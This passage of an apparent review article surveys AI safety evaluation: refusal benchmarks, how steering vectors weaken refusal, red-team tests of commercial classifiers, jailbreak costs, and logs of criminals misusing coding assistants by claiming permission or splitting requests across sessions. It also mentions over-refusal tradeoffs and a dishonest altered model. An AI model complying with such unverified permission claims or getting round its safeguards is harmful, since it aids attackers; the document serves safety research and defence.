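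The altered models nevertheless passed a standard refusal test. Chia and colleagues gave them the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench and had a judge model classify the responses. The unaltered Llama gave unsafe responses to 28 requests, while its two altered versions gave unsafe responses to four and one. The altered versions of the two Qwen models also had attack success rates below 1.5%. Chia and colleagues take this as evidence that their method left the models' general safety guardrails intact.

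The result also exposes a gap in AdvBench, which checks whether a model declines requests that are harmful on their face. Someone who writes that they can't cope any more is not making a harmful request, and refusing to respond would be wrong. The study's own list of harmful traits includes repeatedly telling a person in crisis that the model can't help. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on AdvBench but fail that person. The dishonest Llama in the opposed-prompt study poses a similar problem, because its users asked ordinary questions about completed work and there was nothing to refuse.

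Refusal rates are still useful for measuring whether a model will help someone who openly wants to do harm. Tests for other failures have to examine the content of the model's answers, preferably over more than one message. The more strongly altered Llama scored 3.1 on single messages but averaged 2.3 over 20-turn conversations, while the unaltered model fell only from 4.3 to 4.1.

Even the long conversations were simpler than real ones. The researchers took messages people had written and presented them one sentence at a time, so the simulated user never reacted to the model's replies. Chia and colleagues say they still need to compare the automated scores with human ratings. They ran the models without a safety classifier, as is usual in experiments on open-weight models. A company offering such a model to the public could add a classifier that recognises a crisis and directs the user to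 a helpline. The scores do not measure how many harmful replies that classifier would have stopped.

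## Controlled experiments with activation steering

Experiments with activation steering also provide evidence about prompts, because researchers often derive steering vectors from contrasting prompts, as Herbster and colleagues did. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) used one system prompt that asked for a refusal with an explanation and a safe suggestion, and another that asked for a bare refusal.

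The resulting vector captures part of a prompt's effect in a form that researchers can measure. They can apply it at half strength, reverse it, or calculate how closely its direction matches that of another vector, none of which they can do with a sentence in a system prompt. The vector and the prompt are not interchangeable, though, because Han and colleagues found that prompting seems to add something to the mechanism a model learned in training. A vector's side effect is therefore a reason to test the matching prompt, but it doesn't prove that the prompt shares it.

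### Steering towards safer answers

Some products need finer safety controls than blanket refusal. In *SAFESTEER*, Ghosh, Ziser and colleagues (2025) give the example of a character in a crime game, who has to discuss crime and can't keep refusing. They derived a separate vector for each category of harm, so that an operator could restrict one topic and leave others alone. They wanted the model to answer safely on the same subject instead of refusing.

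Their main tests used harmful questions from three categories, with GPT-4 judging safety and a separate model scoring quality from 0 to 4. These are the best results they obtained when they contrasted harmful questions with a general collection of harmless instructions:

| Model and category | Unsafe answers | Helpfulness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, adult content | 70% → 60% | 0.57 → 0.41 | 2.16 → 2.10 |
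| Llama 2 7B, hate, harassment and violence | 80% → 0% | 0.66 → 0.73 | 2.29 → 1.97 |
| Llama 2 7B, physical harm | 80% → 0% | 0.78 → 0.93 | 2.29 → 1.92 |
| Llama 3 8B, adult content | 87.5% → 0% | 0.87 → 1.00 | 2.72 → 3.54 |
| Llama 3 8B, hate, harassment and violence | 92.5% → 0% | 1.01 → 1.22 | 2.95 → 2.73 |
| Llama 3 8B, physical harm | 80% → 0% | 1.25 → 0.95 | 2.98 → 2.52 |

Coherence fell in five of the six cases. For Llama 3, it fell much further, by a third or more, when the researchers used harmless questions closely matched to the harmful ones. The helpfulness scores are also noisy. Llama 3's score on adult content before any steering was 0.54 in one experiment and 0.87 in the other, a larger difference than steering made in either experiment. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that their method can't be the only safety filter in a real product.

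Kwon and colleagues added a check so that their method steers only if the model's internal state, after it has processed the request, already leans towards refusal. The method pushes towards refusal at the start of the reply, then gradually shifts towards explaining the refusal and suggesting a safe alternative.

Steering Llama 3.1 8B raised the share of replies to harmful requests that offered a safe alternative from 22.4% to 61.1%. But unsafe alternatives also rose, from about 2% of all replies to about 13%, because more replies offered an alternative and a larger share of those replies contained unsafe content (18.0%, up from 8.6%). A longer reply has more room for harmful detail than a one-line refusal. Steering barely changed the rate of safe alternatives on Qwen 2.5 7B, which went from 84.3% to 83.1%.

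The check did protect ordinary use. Llama scored 74.6% on a set of school maths problems before steering and 74.3% after. In the same tests, an earlier selective steering method cut the score to 0.4%, apparently because its check mistook many maths questions for harmful requests. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting a refusal in a second pass may produce better replies, though it requires running the model twice.

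### Side effects of steering other traits

Both of those methods target a model's safety behavior. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested whether vectors for other traits also affect it. They applied vectors for nine traits, including sycophancy, openness and a tendency to hallucinate, in both directions to six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They gave each steered model 100 harmful requests, first plainly and then with two simple text attacks.

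Depending on the trait, steering raised the attack success rate by as much as 57 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 50. Steering towards sycophancy or openness generally raised it, as one might expect of traits that make a model more agreeable. Less predictably, steering towards cooperation with other AI systems or opposition to LGBTQ rights lowered it. The latter also made the Qwen models wrongly refuse more harmless requests. Reversing a vector roughly reversed its effect. Scores on two knowledge tests mostly changed by less than five points, so general damage to the models is unlikely to explain the results.

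Most of the large changes occurred under attack. Li and colleagues state that steering alone typically moved the rate by less than 15 points. However, in the paper's opening illustration, steering Qwen 2.5 14B towards self-awareness without any attack raises the rate by 38 points, from 4% to 42%. The average change for that model on plain requests, over all traits and strengths, was only 3.3 points.

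These figures do not strictly contradict each other, since an average can hide an extreme case. But *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026), a follow-up by two of the same researchers, tested the same trait on the same model. It found a rise of just 8.1 points on plain requests at the highest strength, and 39.1 points under one of the simple attacks. The follow-up used a different judge, which may account for some of the gap. The 42% figure might also come from a test that included an attack. Either way, it is a poor guide to what steering alone usually does to this model.

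Steering alone can have large effects on other models. In the follow-up, a vector for corrigibility (the willingness to accept correction) raised Llama 3.1 8B's rate on plain requests by 43.7 points at the highest strength and by 16.1 points at two-thirds of that strength.

### Overlap with the refusal direction

Li and colleagues explain the side effects geometrically. They build on a 2024 finding by Arditi and co-workers that a single direction in a model's internal state largely controls whether it refuses. Any steering vector that is not exactly perpendicular to this direction also moves the state along it:

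*movement along the refusal direction = steering strength × length of the vector × cosine of the angle between them*

The cosine is 1 if the vector points the same way as refusal, 0 if the two are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Just as someone walking north-west also travels west, a vector for openness that points partly away from refusal will weaken refusal, even if nobody intended it to.

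For each model, the researchers compared the cosines of the nine vectors with their effects on attack success. Under one attack, the cosine explained at least 85% of the variation between traits in every model except the smallest, Qwen 2.5 3B, where it explained 2%. Across all the models, it explained between 61% and 92% of the variation on plain requests (66% for Qwen 2.5 3B) and between 64% and 98% under the other attack (88% for Qwen 2.5 3B). Each percentage is based on only nine vectors, but the relationship appeared in almost every combination of model and test.

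To test whether the correlation was causal, Li and colleagues removed the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction and repeated the tests. The average change in attack success shrank by about 15% to 25% in the five larger models and by 11% in the smallest, which suggests that the removed part was not responsible for the whole effect. For Qwen 2.5 14B under one attack, the change fell from 20.6 points to 17.4.

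The overlap therefore predicts the side effect well but causes only a modest part of it. The researchers suggest that refusal depends on several directions, and that later layers may restore the component removed from the vector. If vectors that oppose the main refusal direction also tend to oppose the others, the overlap could predict the damage well even though removing that direction repairs little of it.

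### Steering for harmless aims

*Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) tested steering for two aims that a developer might really have. One was to make models refuse fewer harmless requests, and the other was to make them answer in JSON, a structured text format that other software can read. The researchers derived a steering vector for each aim from harmless data and applied the vectors to three open-weight models. The simulated attackers could only send messages and see the replies.

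The vectors had their intended effects. In Gemma 7B, wrong refusals fell from 18% to 1%, and the share of replies in valid JSON rose from 69% to 81%. The table compares some of the gains with the losses, measured on 400 harmful requests. In the adaptive attack, an automated attacker keeps rewriting a request in response to the model's replies.

| Model and aim | Change in usefulness | Harmful requests | Attack success rate |
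|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, fewer refusals | Wrong refusals 2% → 0% | Plain | 2% → 38.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, JSON | Valid JSON 61% → 74% | Plain | 0% → 11.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, fewer refusals | Wrong refusals 9% → 6% | Adaptive attack | 77% → 95% |
| Llama 2 7B, JSON | Valid JSON 61% → 74% | Adaptive attack | 77% → 88.75% |

Llama 3 had almost nothing to gain from steering against refusal, which made it answer two more of every 100 harmless requests and about 36 more of every 100 harmful ones. The weaker refusal of harmful requests is not very surprising, since the vector was meant to reduce refusal. The JSON result is more worrying, because a developer would have little reason to run safety tests after changing the output format. With two other attacks on Llama 2, JSON steering raised the success rate by four and six percentage points, but these tests used only 50 requests, so the differences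 are two or three answers.

Xiong and colleagues trace both effects to the first few tokens of the reply. They write the probability of a whole reply as

*P(reply) = P(first few tokens) × P(the rest, given the first few tokens)*

They adopt an earlier hypothesis that safety training works mainly on the first factor, by making the model very likely to open with a refusal. After "I'm sorry", the most natural continuation is the rest of an apology. A JSON reply instead begins with a bracket, and the requested data naturally follows. Steering can therefore weaken refusal even if it affects only the opening of the reply.

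To test this, the researchers measured how much steering changed the next-token probabilities at each position in 125 harmful answers. The change was largest in the first few tokens and then quickly levelled off. Steering also moved the internal states produced by harmful requests towards those produced by harmless ones. In a two-dimensional map of one late layer, about 60% of the steered harmful requests crossed to the harmless side. The exact percentage means little because such maps distort distances. However, Chen and colleagues saw a similar movement when they added harmful examples to a prompt.

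These measurements show where steering has its largest effect, but they do not prove that the changed opening causes the harmful answer. That explanation is compatible with the overlap with the refusal direction, since pushing a model away from that direction would also make an apologetic opening less likely. Xiong and colleagues recommend treating a steering vector like a software patch and repeating the safety tests whenever someone changes the vector, its strength or where it acts.

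### Broader tests

Testing with plain harmful requests may not be enough. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé III (2026) used five steering methods to stop models refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They tried to preserve proper refusals by including examples of them when deriving the vectors. They measured the share of safe responses to 100 harmful requests, both plain and combined with 25 known jailbreaks. The changes in the table are in percentage points and cover all five methods.

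| Model | Plain requests, unsteered | Change | With jailbreaks, unsteered | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | −10 to +1 | 55% | −30 to −19 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88% | −3 to +5 | 60% | −18 to −5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95% | −8 to +1 | 92% | −15 to −8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 92% | +4 | 60% | −16 to −10 |

A developer who tested only plain requests would often have seen little or no loss of safety. One method raised Llama 3.1 8B's compliance with a difficult set of harmless requests from 43% to 100%, while its safety fell by three points on plain harmful requests and by 25 points when jailbreaks were used. Goyal and Daumé III found that jailbreak text makes the model's internal state for a harmful request resemble its state for a harmless one. A vector that encourages compliance with harmless requests then also encourages compliance with the disguised request. Goyal and Daumé III withheld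 settings that could weaken deployed models.

They found a similar problem in a task unrelated to refusal. Steering a model to rely on documents supplied with a question made it better at using relevant ones, but also more susceptible to irrelevant or misleading text. Robustness therefore needs a separate test even when the aim of steering has no obvious connection to harmful requests.

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, looked for side effects across 18 datasets covering nine aspects of safety. They applied five steering methods to three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, aiming to suppress refusal or to reduce bias or hallucination. They summarise the side effects of each intervention as

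*side effects = √(average of the squared changes on all the other tests)*

Squaring stops rises and falls from cancelling out and gives large changes extra weight. But a 30-point change on only one test out of ten gives about 9.5 points, the same as a 9.5-point change on all ten, so the individual results are more informative. Social behaviour, which includes sycophancy and needlessly prolonging conversations, worsened by up to 76%. Suppressing refusal often impaired moral judgement as well, by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination shifted political answers by up to 25% to the right in one model and 28% to the left in another.

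These are the largest effects among many combinations, so they are not typical. The benchmark is also one-sided, because Siu and colleagues did not try to strengthen refusal. Earlier work had found that pushing every reply towards refusal makes a model refuse everything, and their unsteered models already complied with fewer than 5% of the harmful requests. The check that Kwon and colleagues added is one way to avoid indiscriminate refusal.

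### Removing the safety cost

Li and Kasneci developed a more effective repair than removing the standard refusal direction. For each vector, they used optimisation to search for one direction whose removal would restore refusal of harmful requests. The search also had to preserve the vector's intended effect and avoid extra refusals of harmless requests. They tested the repair on vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness, using plain requests and six attacks. The average attack success rates were:

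| Vector | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Standard refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| New repair | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

The repair also worked against three attacks that the researchers had left out of the optimisation. On average, the repaired vectors had 105% of the original vectors' intended effect in Qwen 2.5 7B, 113% in Llama and 88% in Qwen 2.5 14B. The rate of wrong refusals hardly changed on ordinary requests. On harmless requests that sound dangerous, it was at most 3.2 percentage points higher than in the unsteered models.

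In both Qwen models, attack success was lower with the repaired vectors than without steering, so the vectors must strengthen refusal as well as avoid damage. Because the optimisation rewards this strengthening, the table does not show how much of the improvement comes from removing a harmful component and how much from adding a protective effect.

The harmful part is also harder to separate than these averages suggest. When the researchers dropped the requirements to preserve the trait and avoid wrong refusals, the repair for one vector raised wrong refusals by about 50 points. Removing two directions from another vector lowered attack success slightly further than removing one, but halved the intended effect. Some harm also remained in the worst cases. At its highest strength, the corrigibility vector raised the success rate of one attack on Llama by 47.2 points before the repair and by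 12.5 points after it.

Each vector needs its own repair, because the directions that the optimisation found for different traits were similar but not identical. When Li and Kasneci averaged three of them and removed the result from a sycophancy vector, the rise in attack success fell from 10.6 points to 4.7. A repair made for that vector instead lowered attack success by 5.5 points. A vector that only made answers shorter raised attack success by 8 points, and its repaired version lowered it by 12.3. Each repair takes about 90 to 120 minutes on one high-end graphics processor. A company can easily afford that, but someone still has to know that the vector needs repairing.

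### Who benefits from the repair

On a hosted model, the repair protects against users who want harmful answers as well as the developer's own mistakes. The attacks that the original vector made easier become harder again, and users can't remove the repair because the developer controls the model's internal state. The protection still depends on the developer wanting the model to be safe.

The person running an open-weight model chooses the vector, so someone who wants fewer refusals can leave the repair out. The research may help such a person a little, since a method that isolates what weakens refusal also identifies it. But anyone with the weights can already undo the safety training by retraining the model, so the additional risk is probably small. The repair is most likely to help people who adapt open-weight models for honest purposes without realising that a vector for brevity or JSON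 can weaken refusal. If steering software applied the repair by default, they would get it without having to know about the problem.

### Old and small models

None of these studies tested a current leading model. The largest model tested had 32 billion parameters, and several experiments used Llama 2, which dates from 2023. It is unclear how the effects change with model size. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, Li and colleagues found that the average change under one attack grew from 3.3 points in the 3-billion-parameter model to 17.9 in the 32-billion-parameter one, but on plain requests it fell from 3.7 points to 2.2.

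The attack success rates are also hard to compare between studies, because each study used its own automated judge and selection of attacks. The differences within a study are more reliable, because the researchers scored the steered and unsteered models the same way. They ran all the models without a safety classifier, as is usual with open-weight models.

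## Adversarial tests of deployed models

Companies usually run their models with the safety classifiers that laboratory experiments leave out. They also invite outsiders to attack the complete system, and a few government bodies and nonprofits run their own tests. Most published results concern help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

### Anthropic's classifier tests

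*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tested four classifier designs against people competing for rewards. The testers looked for a single approach that would get Anthropic's model Claude to answer eight questions about weapons. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high on a list of criteria as an answer from a model without safeguards. In the table, an attack is high-risk if it succeeded on at least six questions and universal if it succeeded on all eight.

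| Classifier design | Attempts | High-risk attacks | Universal jailbreaks | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 |
| One classifier reads request and reply together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 28 |
| Two stages, the first reading Claude's internal state | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 |

The last design takes little extra computation because its first stage uses numbers that Claude has already computed. This stage reads the model's internal state, without changing it, to detect patterns typical of harmful exchanges. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system uses a weighted average of the two stages' scores to decide whether to block the exchange.

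Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last design and found one high-risk attack, which took 30 hours to find. Universal jailbreaks were clearly hard for these testers to find. The evidence that the last design is stronger than the third is much weaker. If the two were equally strong, the chance of seeing at most one high-risk attack in 198,000 attempts would still be about 48%. Even if the last design were only as strong as the previous generation, the chance would be about 12%.

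The zeros also cover only what people in the reward programme found. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks in the third design, using automated tools and substantial effort.

### The UK institute's tests of OpenAI's models

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests models from several companies. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, reported that every leading model it had tested could be jailbroken. For some models, the time needed had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. Getting help with biological misuse took about five hours, but getting other harmful content took only about ten minutes. Scores on general capability tests explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks, and Davies attributed the improvements to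 engineering effort.

In April 2026 the institute tested the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the institute's researchers needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had provided, including in agentic tasks, where the model takes many steps and uses software tools. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. The six-hour figure therefore applies to the system before those updates.

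*GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, an article by the security company Penligent, summarises OpenAI's system card for the next model. A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards. The institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in this model too, in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced the reported attacks and added defences against them, but experts evidently still found others. OpenAI had also spent the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a single A100, a data-centre chip, searching for universal jailbreaks automatically.

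### Seven outside tests of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. When its classifiers flag a request, the older, less capable Claude Opus 4.8 usually answers instead. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports seven outside tests of the cyber safeguards. Some testers attacked a version of Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards ("stand-in" in the table).

| Tester | Target and effort | Result |
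|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5; a few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single questions within hours; later some steps of agentic tasks, but no reliable completion |
| Public competition | Stand-in; about 100,000 attempts and 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two that each worked on one task |
| Private competition | Fable 5; 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly the stand-in; five days adapting one attack, about five seeking a universal one | One hard task and several simpler ones; no universal jailbreak |
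| 10a Labs | Mostly the stand-in; about 20 hours on one task | No success |
| ALICE | Stand-in | Inconsistent blocking of borderline requests; no task completed |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5; 30 publicly known jailbreaks | No compliance with single harmful requests |

The first and last rows concern the same final safeguards. The unnamed partner tried 30 known jailbreaks and none worked, but the institute developed a new one within hours. A system that blocks every known jailbreak may therefore still fail quickly against a skilled team, and a company that tests only against known attacks will overestimate its protection.

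Anthropic wrote that it expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. The institute's results are consistent with that for long agentic tasks but not for single questions. Anthropic had concentrated on long tasks because it considers them the main route to widespread abuse. The institute called its findings interim and was still modifying its attack at the time of release. It also warned against comparing its hours for Fable 5 with those for other models, since it had to adapt its methods to a new setting. Fable 5's few hours and GPT-5.5's six therefore do not show which system was stronger.

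Anthropic tested its models internally with an automated attacker that could take up to 400 turns and backtrack whenever a classifier blocked it. With each model's normal safeguards in place, the attacker got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of a set of short cyber tasks, Opus 4.8 to complete 57% and Fable 5 to complete 5%. Anthropic chose tasks that models at the level of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually do, so that a failure would reflect the safeguards and not a lack of ability. This makes the test fair, but it also means that an attacker refused by Fable 5 could often have got the same work from an older Claude model. The safeguards matter most for tasks that only the newer model can do, and the test included few of those.

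### The same attacks on four companies' models

Companies mostly compare a new model with its predecessor, which doesn't show how it compares with a competitor's. The nonprofit FAR.AI (2026), in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, ran the same attacks under the same conditions on four leading models. It built a toolkit that automatically combined known jailbreak components, and sent several hundred thousand prompts. It called an attack universal if the attack succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, and estimated how much it would cost an attacker using the toolkit to find a universal attack.

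FAR.AI found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks in Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's AI company, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none in Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Breaking Grok cost $58 across every domain tested, or $24 for cyberattacks alone. Breaking Gemini cost less than $300. FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak this way in either of the other two models, if one exists, would cost more than $14,000. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, which one of the researchers co-wrote, puts the number of universal jailbreaks at "tens to hundreds".

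Because all four models faced the same attacks, this is the best public evidence that protection varies greatly between companies. The dollar figures are less reliable because they represent an attacker who puts in little effort, and FAR.AI found that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold for some models. The UK institute found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 before its launch, while FAR.AI's toolkit found none in July. This may be because OpenAI had addressed the reported attacks by then, but experts can also invent attacks that a toolkit of known parts doesn't contain. The $14,000 is therefore a lower limit for one method, and the cheapest attack could cost much less.

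### Speed, breadth and quality

The time to a first jailbreak depends on how many people are looking. If a team has the same chance of success in every hour, and several equally good teams work independently, then

*average time to the first success = average time for one team ÷ number of teams*

Anthropic's testers found no universal jailbreaks in 1,736 hours. By the formula, they would have had a 5% chance of that result even if they found such jailbreaks at an average rate of one per 580 hours, so the test can't confidently rule out a rate that high. At that rate, a hundred such testers working at once would need about six hours on average to find one. Real testers differ in skill and learn from their failures, so this estimate is rough. But a public model is exposed to far more than a hundred people, and only one of them has to succeed and share the result.

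Researchers also differ on how broadly a jailbreak must work to count as universal. The only high-risk attack on Anthropic's last design succeeded on six or seven of the eight questions. The headline result of no universal jailbreak is accurate under the standard that requires all eight. Under FAR.AI's standard, the attack would count as universal if it succeeded on seven. It would count in either case under an earlier definition that Cunningham and colleagues quote, which requires only a majority.

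Jailbreaks also differ in how many steps they can sustain. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the US think tank CNAS, calls this depth and lists it separately from breadth. The GPT-5.5 jailbreak had both. The institute's attack on Fable 5 quickly produced single answers but only sometimes got the model through several steps of an agentic task. A jailbreak needs a great deal of depth to make a model carry out an intrusion, but none to get a single fact from it.

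A jailbreak may also make a model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues measured this by applying two attacks to Claude Opus 4 while it answered GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under the other. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the model kept about half of its advantage over guessing under the first attack and about 15% under the second.

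Such a loss would be reassuring only if every jailbreak caused it. The researchers point out how much the loss varied and expect attackers to find methods that preserve more ability. The GPT-5.6 results support that expectation. According to Penligent's summary, the institute's jailbreaks did not appear to lower the model's scores on public tests of offensive security. The GPQA result shows that a jailbreak can badly damage a model's answers, but it comes from harmless exam questions and only two attacks, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

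OpenAI now rates a jailbreak by checking first how much forbidden help it unlocks and then how much worse it makes the model perform (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026).

### What classifiers add

In laboratory tests by Chen and colleagues, attacks succeeded on 40% to 77% of harmful requests when the models had no extra defence. Anthropic's testers needed tens of thousands of attempts for each serious success. Much of that gap must come from the classifiers, but not all of it, because the tests also differed in other ways. Anthropic's models were newer and mostly larger, and an attack had to work on at least six questions to count as high-risk, whereas Chen and colleagues counted single answers.

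OpenAI's figures separate the layers better. It tested each model without its outer safeguards, on prompts that automated attackers had written to defeat earlier models:

| Risk area | GPT-5.6 Sol, safe refusals | GPT-6 Astra, safe refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Cyber | 59.0% | 91.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused the biology prompts by itself, yet FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak when it attacked the complete system. The outer safeguards probably explain much of the difference. OpenAI says it had strengthened them for GPT-5.6, partly by adding classifiers that read the model's internal state. The comparison with Astra exaggerates Sol's weakness, because OpenAI picked prompts designed to beat models of Sol's generation. It also slightly overstates Astra's strength, because half the prompts came from an attacker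 that OpenAI had used to generate Astra's training data, although the other half came from one it had kept out of training.

Classifiers protect only the subjects they cover. On harmful requests from 16 policy areas, Fable 5 with its classifiers gave harmless responses 96.9% of the time, about the same as the 97.1% for Mythos 5, which is the same model without some of the safeguards. Most of those areas lie outside cybersecurity and biology, where the additional classifiers act. A protective system prompt had a larger effect. On Anthropic's claude.ai website, where the model also has such a prompt, the rate was 98.5%. Wrong refusals of harmless requests rose from 0.01% to 0.49%, so protective prompting has a small downside in a commercial product too.

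### What classifiers cost

Cunningham and colleagues ran their last design on real traffic for a month without letting it block anything, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. They compared this with 0.38% in an earlier published test. Their own comparison of the four designs shows a smaller improvement, since the previous generation flagged only 0.073%. The last design saves a great deal of computing but flags somewhat more queries than the third design, which flagged 0.036%.

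These percentages include correctly flagged queries, so they are not error rates. Most flags could still be mistakes. If ten queries in a million were dangerous and the system caught all of them, 490 of its 500 flags would be wrong. In an earlier comparison, the classifier that reads Claude's internal state flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the external classifiers did, so biologists and chemists are likely to be wrongly flagged more often than other users.

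Fable 5's safeguards intervene far more often. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic's launch announcement, reports that they intervene in less than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes catch harmless requests. That figure is not comparable with 0.05%, because a session can contain many queries. When the safeguards intervene, the user normally gets an answer from Opus 4.8 instead of a refusal. Anthropic also chose to block some security work that could serve either attack or defence, and it directs people who want to do that work to a verification programme.

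SecureBio, an outside organisation, tested for OpenAI how often its models refused dangerous and harmless biology requests. With safeguards on, GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. A company that blocks more dangerous requests by refusing a wider range of requests will usually block more honest users too. Avoiding this requires a classifier that better distinguishes dangerous requests from harmless ones, which is harder to build.

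### Which results are out of date

Every result here describes one version of a system. According to CNAS, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 in June after a reported jailbreak, and Anthropic responded by cutting off all public access. The model returned on July 1 with a new classifier. This classifier blocks the jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. The tests in the June system card therefore concern an older configuration. Anthropic has since updated the model twice, most recently with Fable 5.2 in November, according to its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

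The September results for GPT-6 Astra supersede those for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as a guide to OpenAI's strongest models. Four private red-teaming companies attacked Astra's complete safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required the model to give forbidden help and retain its ability. Some attacks may still have got through, because those that unlocked little or spoiled the answers would not have qualified. OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that produced help with developing software exploits, and the company says it added defences against them.

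### Access, skill and who publishes

Authorised testers often have advantages that ordinary attackers lack. The four companies testing Astra could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked them. OpenAI's internal testers could also read the model's hidden reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. In earlier work on biological safeguards, OpenAI gave the UK institute unreleased prototypes, models with some guardrails removed, and the reasoning of its safety monitors. It also switched off some protections so that the institute could test the rest separately. An expert team's time of six hours with this kind of help is weak evidence of how long a newcomer would need.

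Participants in the Fable 5 competitions couldn't run automated attacks through an API or rewind a conversation after a block, both of which a real attacker might do. They also made most of their attempts against the stand-in, whose classifiers are similar but not identical to Fable 5's. The protection may therefore be weaker than the thousand hours without a universal jailbreak suggest, though it may also be stronger than the institute's few hours suggest.

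Scoring is another source of error. Anthropic relied on automated judges for its classifier tests, and such judges are least reliable on unusual responses. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), an outside study of three Claude models, used a stricter rule, counting an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed.

Developers also control much of what the public learns. The institute's findings on Fable 5 appeared in Anthropic's system card, and OpenAI publishes a summary of its safeguards report that omits details useful to attackers. FAR.AI also withheld some of its attacks. There are good reasons for this, but outsiders can't check whether the published tests are typical. The companies have released some unflattering results, including jailbreaks in every round for GPT-5.6 and a break within hours for Fable 5, which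 makes large-scale concealment less likely.

Independent publication is too irregular to fill the gap. The UK AI Security Institute listed two new red-team posts between September and November 2026. One covered how to evaluate monitors of AI systems, and the other covered unsanctioned actions by GPT-6 Astra in simulations. Neither gave a new jailbreak time that could be compared with the six hours for GPT-5.5.

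## Records of real misuse

Authorised testers count how often they break a system's safeguards, but people who misuse a model just want the work done, and few keep a public record of it. Evidence about them comes mainly from jailbreaks posted online, logs that criminals exposed by accident, companies' reports on accounts they banned, and interviews.

### Jailbreaks shared online

Early research collected jailbreak prompts. In *Do Anything Now*, named after a popular ChatGPT jailbreak, Shen and colleagues gathered 1,405 prompts that people had posted between December 2022 and December 2023. A few dozen of the accounts that posted them had kept improving their prompts for more than three months. The collection shows that many people wanted to get past safety training and helped each other do it, but it doesn't show who used the prompts or what they went on to ask.

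*Say it's only fictional* (2024), published by ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, describes far-right users who jailbroke AI tools to spread harmful content faster.

### Criminals' own logs

In August 2026, Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, published a study of what criminals had typed into commercial coding assistants. Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini leave logs of the user's prompts on the machine where they run. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, the criminals had exposed these logs online through their own security mistakes.

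The researchers found no sophisticated jailbreaks. Usually the user simply claimed to have permission, for example by saying they owned the target or were taking part in an authorised exercise, and the model complied without proof. Some users divided a project among several sessions so that no single request looked dangerous. Others used ordinary prompt-based steering, saving a general claim of permission as a standing instruction that the assistant would read at the start of every session.

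The main cases differed in how much the model resisted and in what the user achieved:

| Activity | The model's resistance | Documented result |
|---|---|---|
| Tool for flooding websites with traffic | Objected after building the basic tool | Operator apparently controlled nearly 2,000 Android TVs |
| Bulk email to tens of millions of addresses | Objected, then gave way | Working system with persistent faults |
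| Theft of passwords and keys from web servers | No conversation recovered | Data from 54 systems |
| Attacks on apps inside the messaging service Telegram | Refused, so the user switched models | Copied a database of over 1,300 users |
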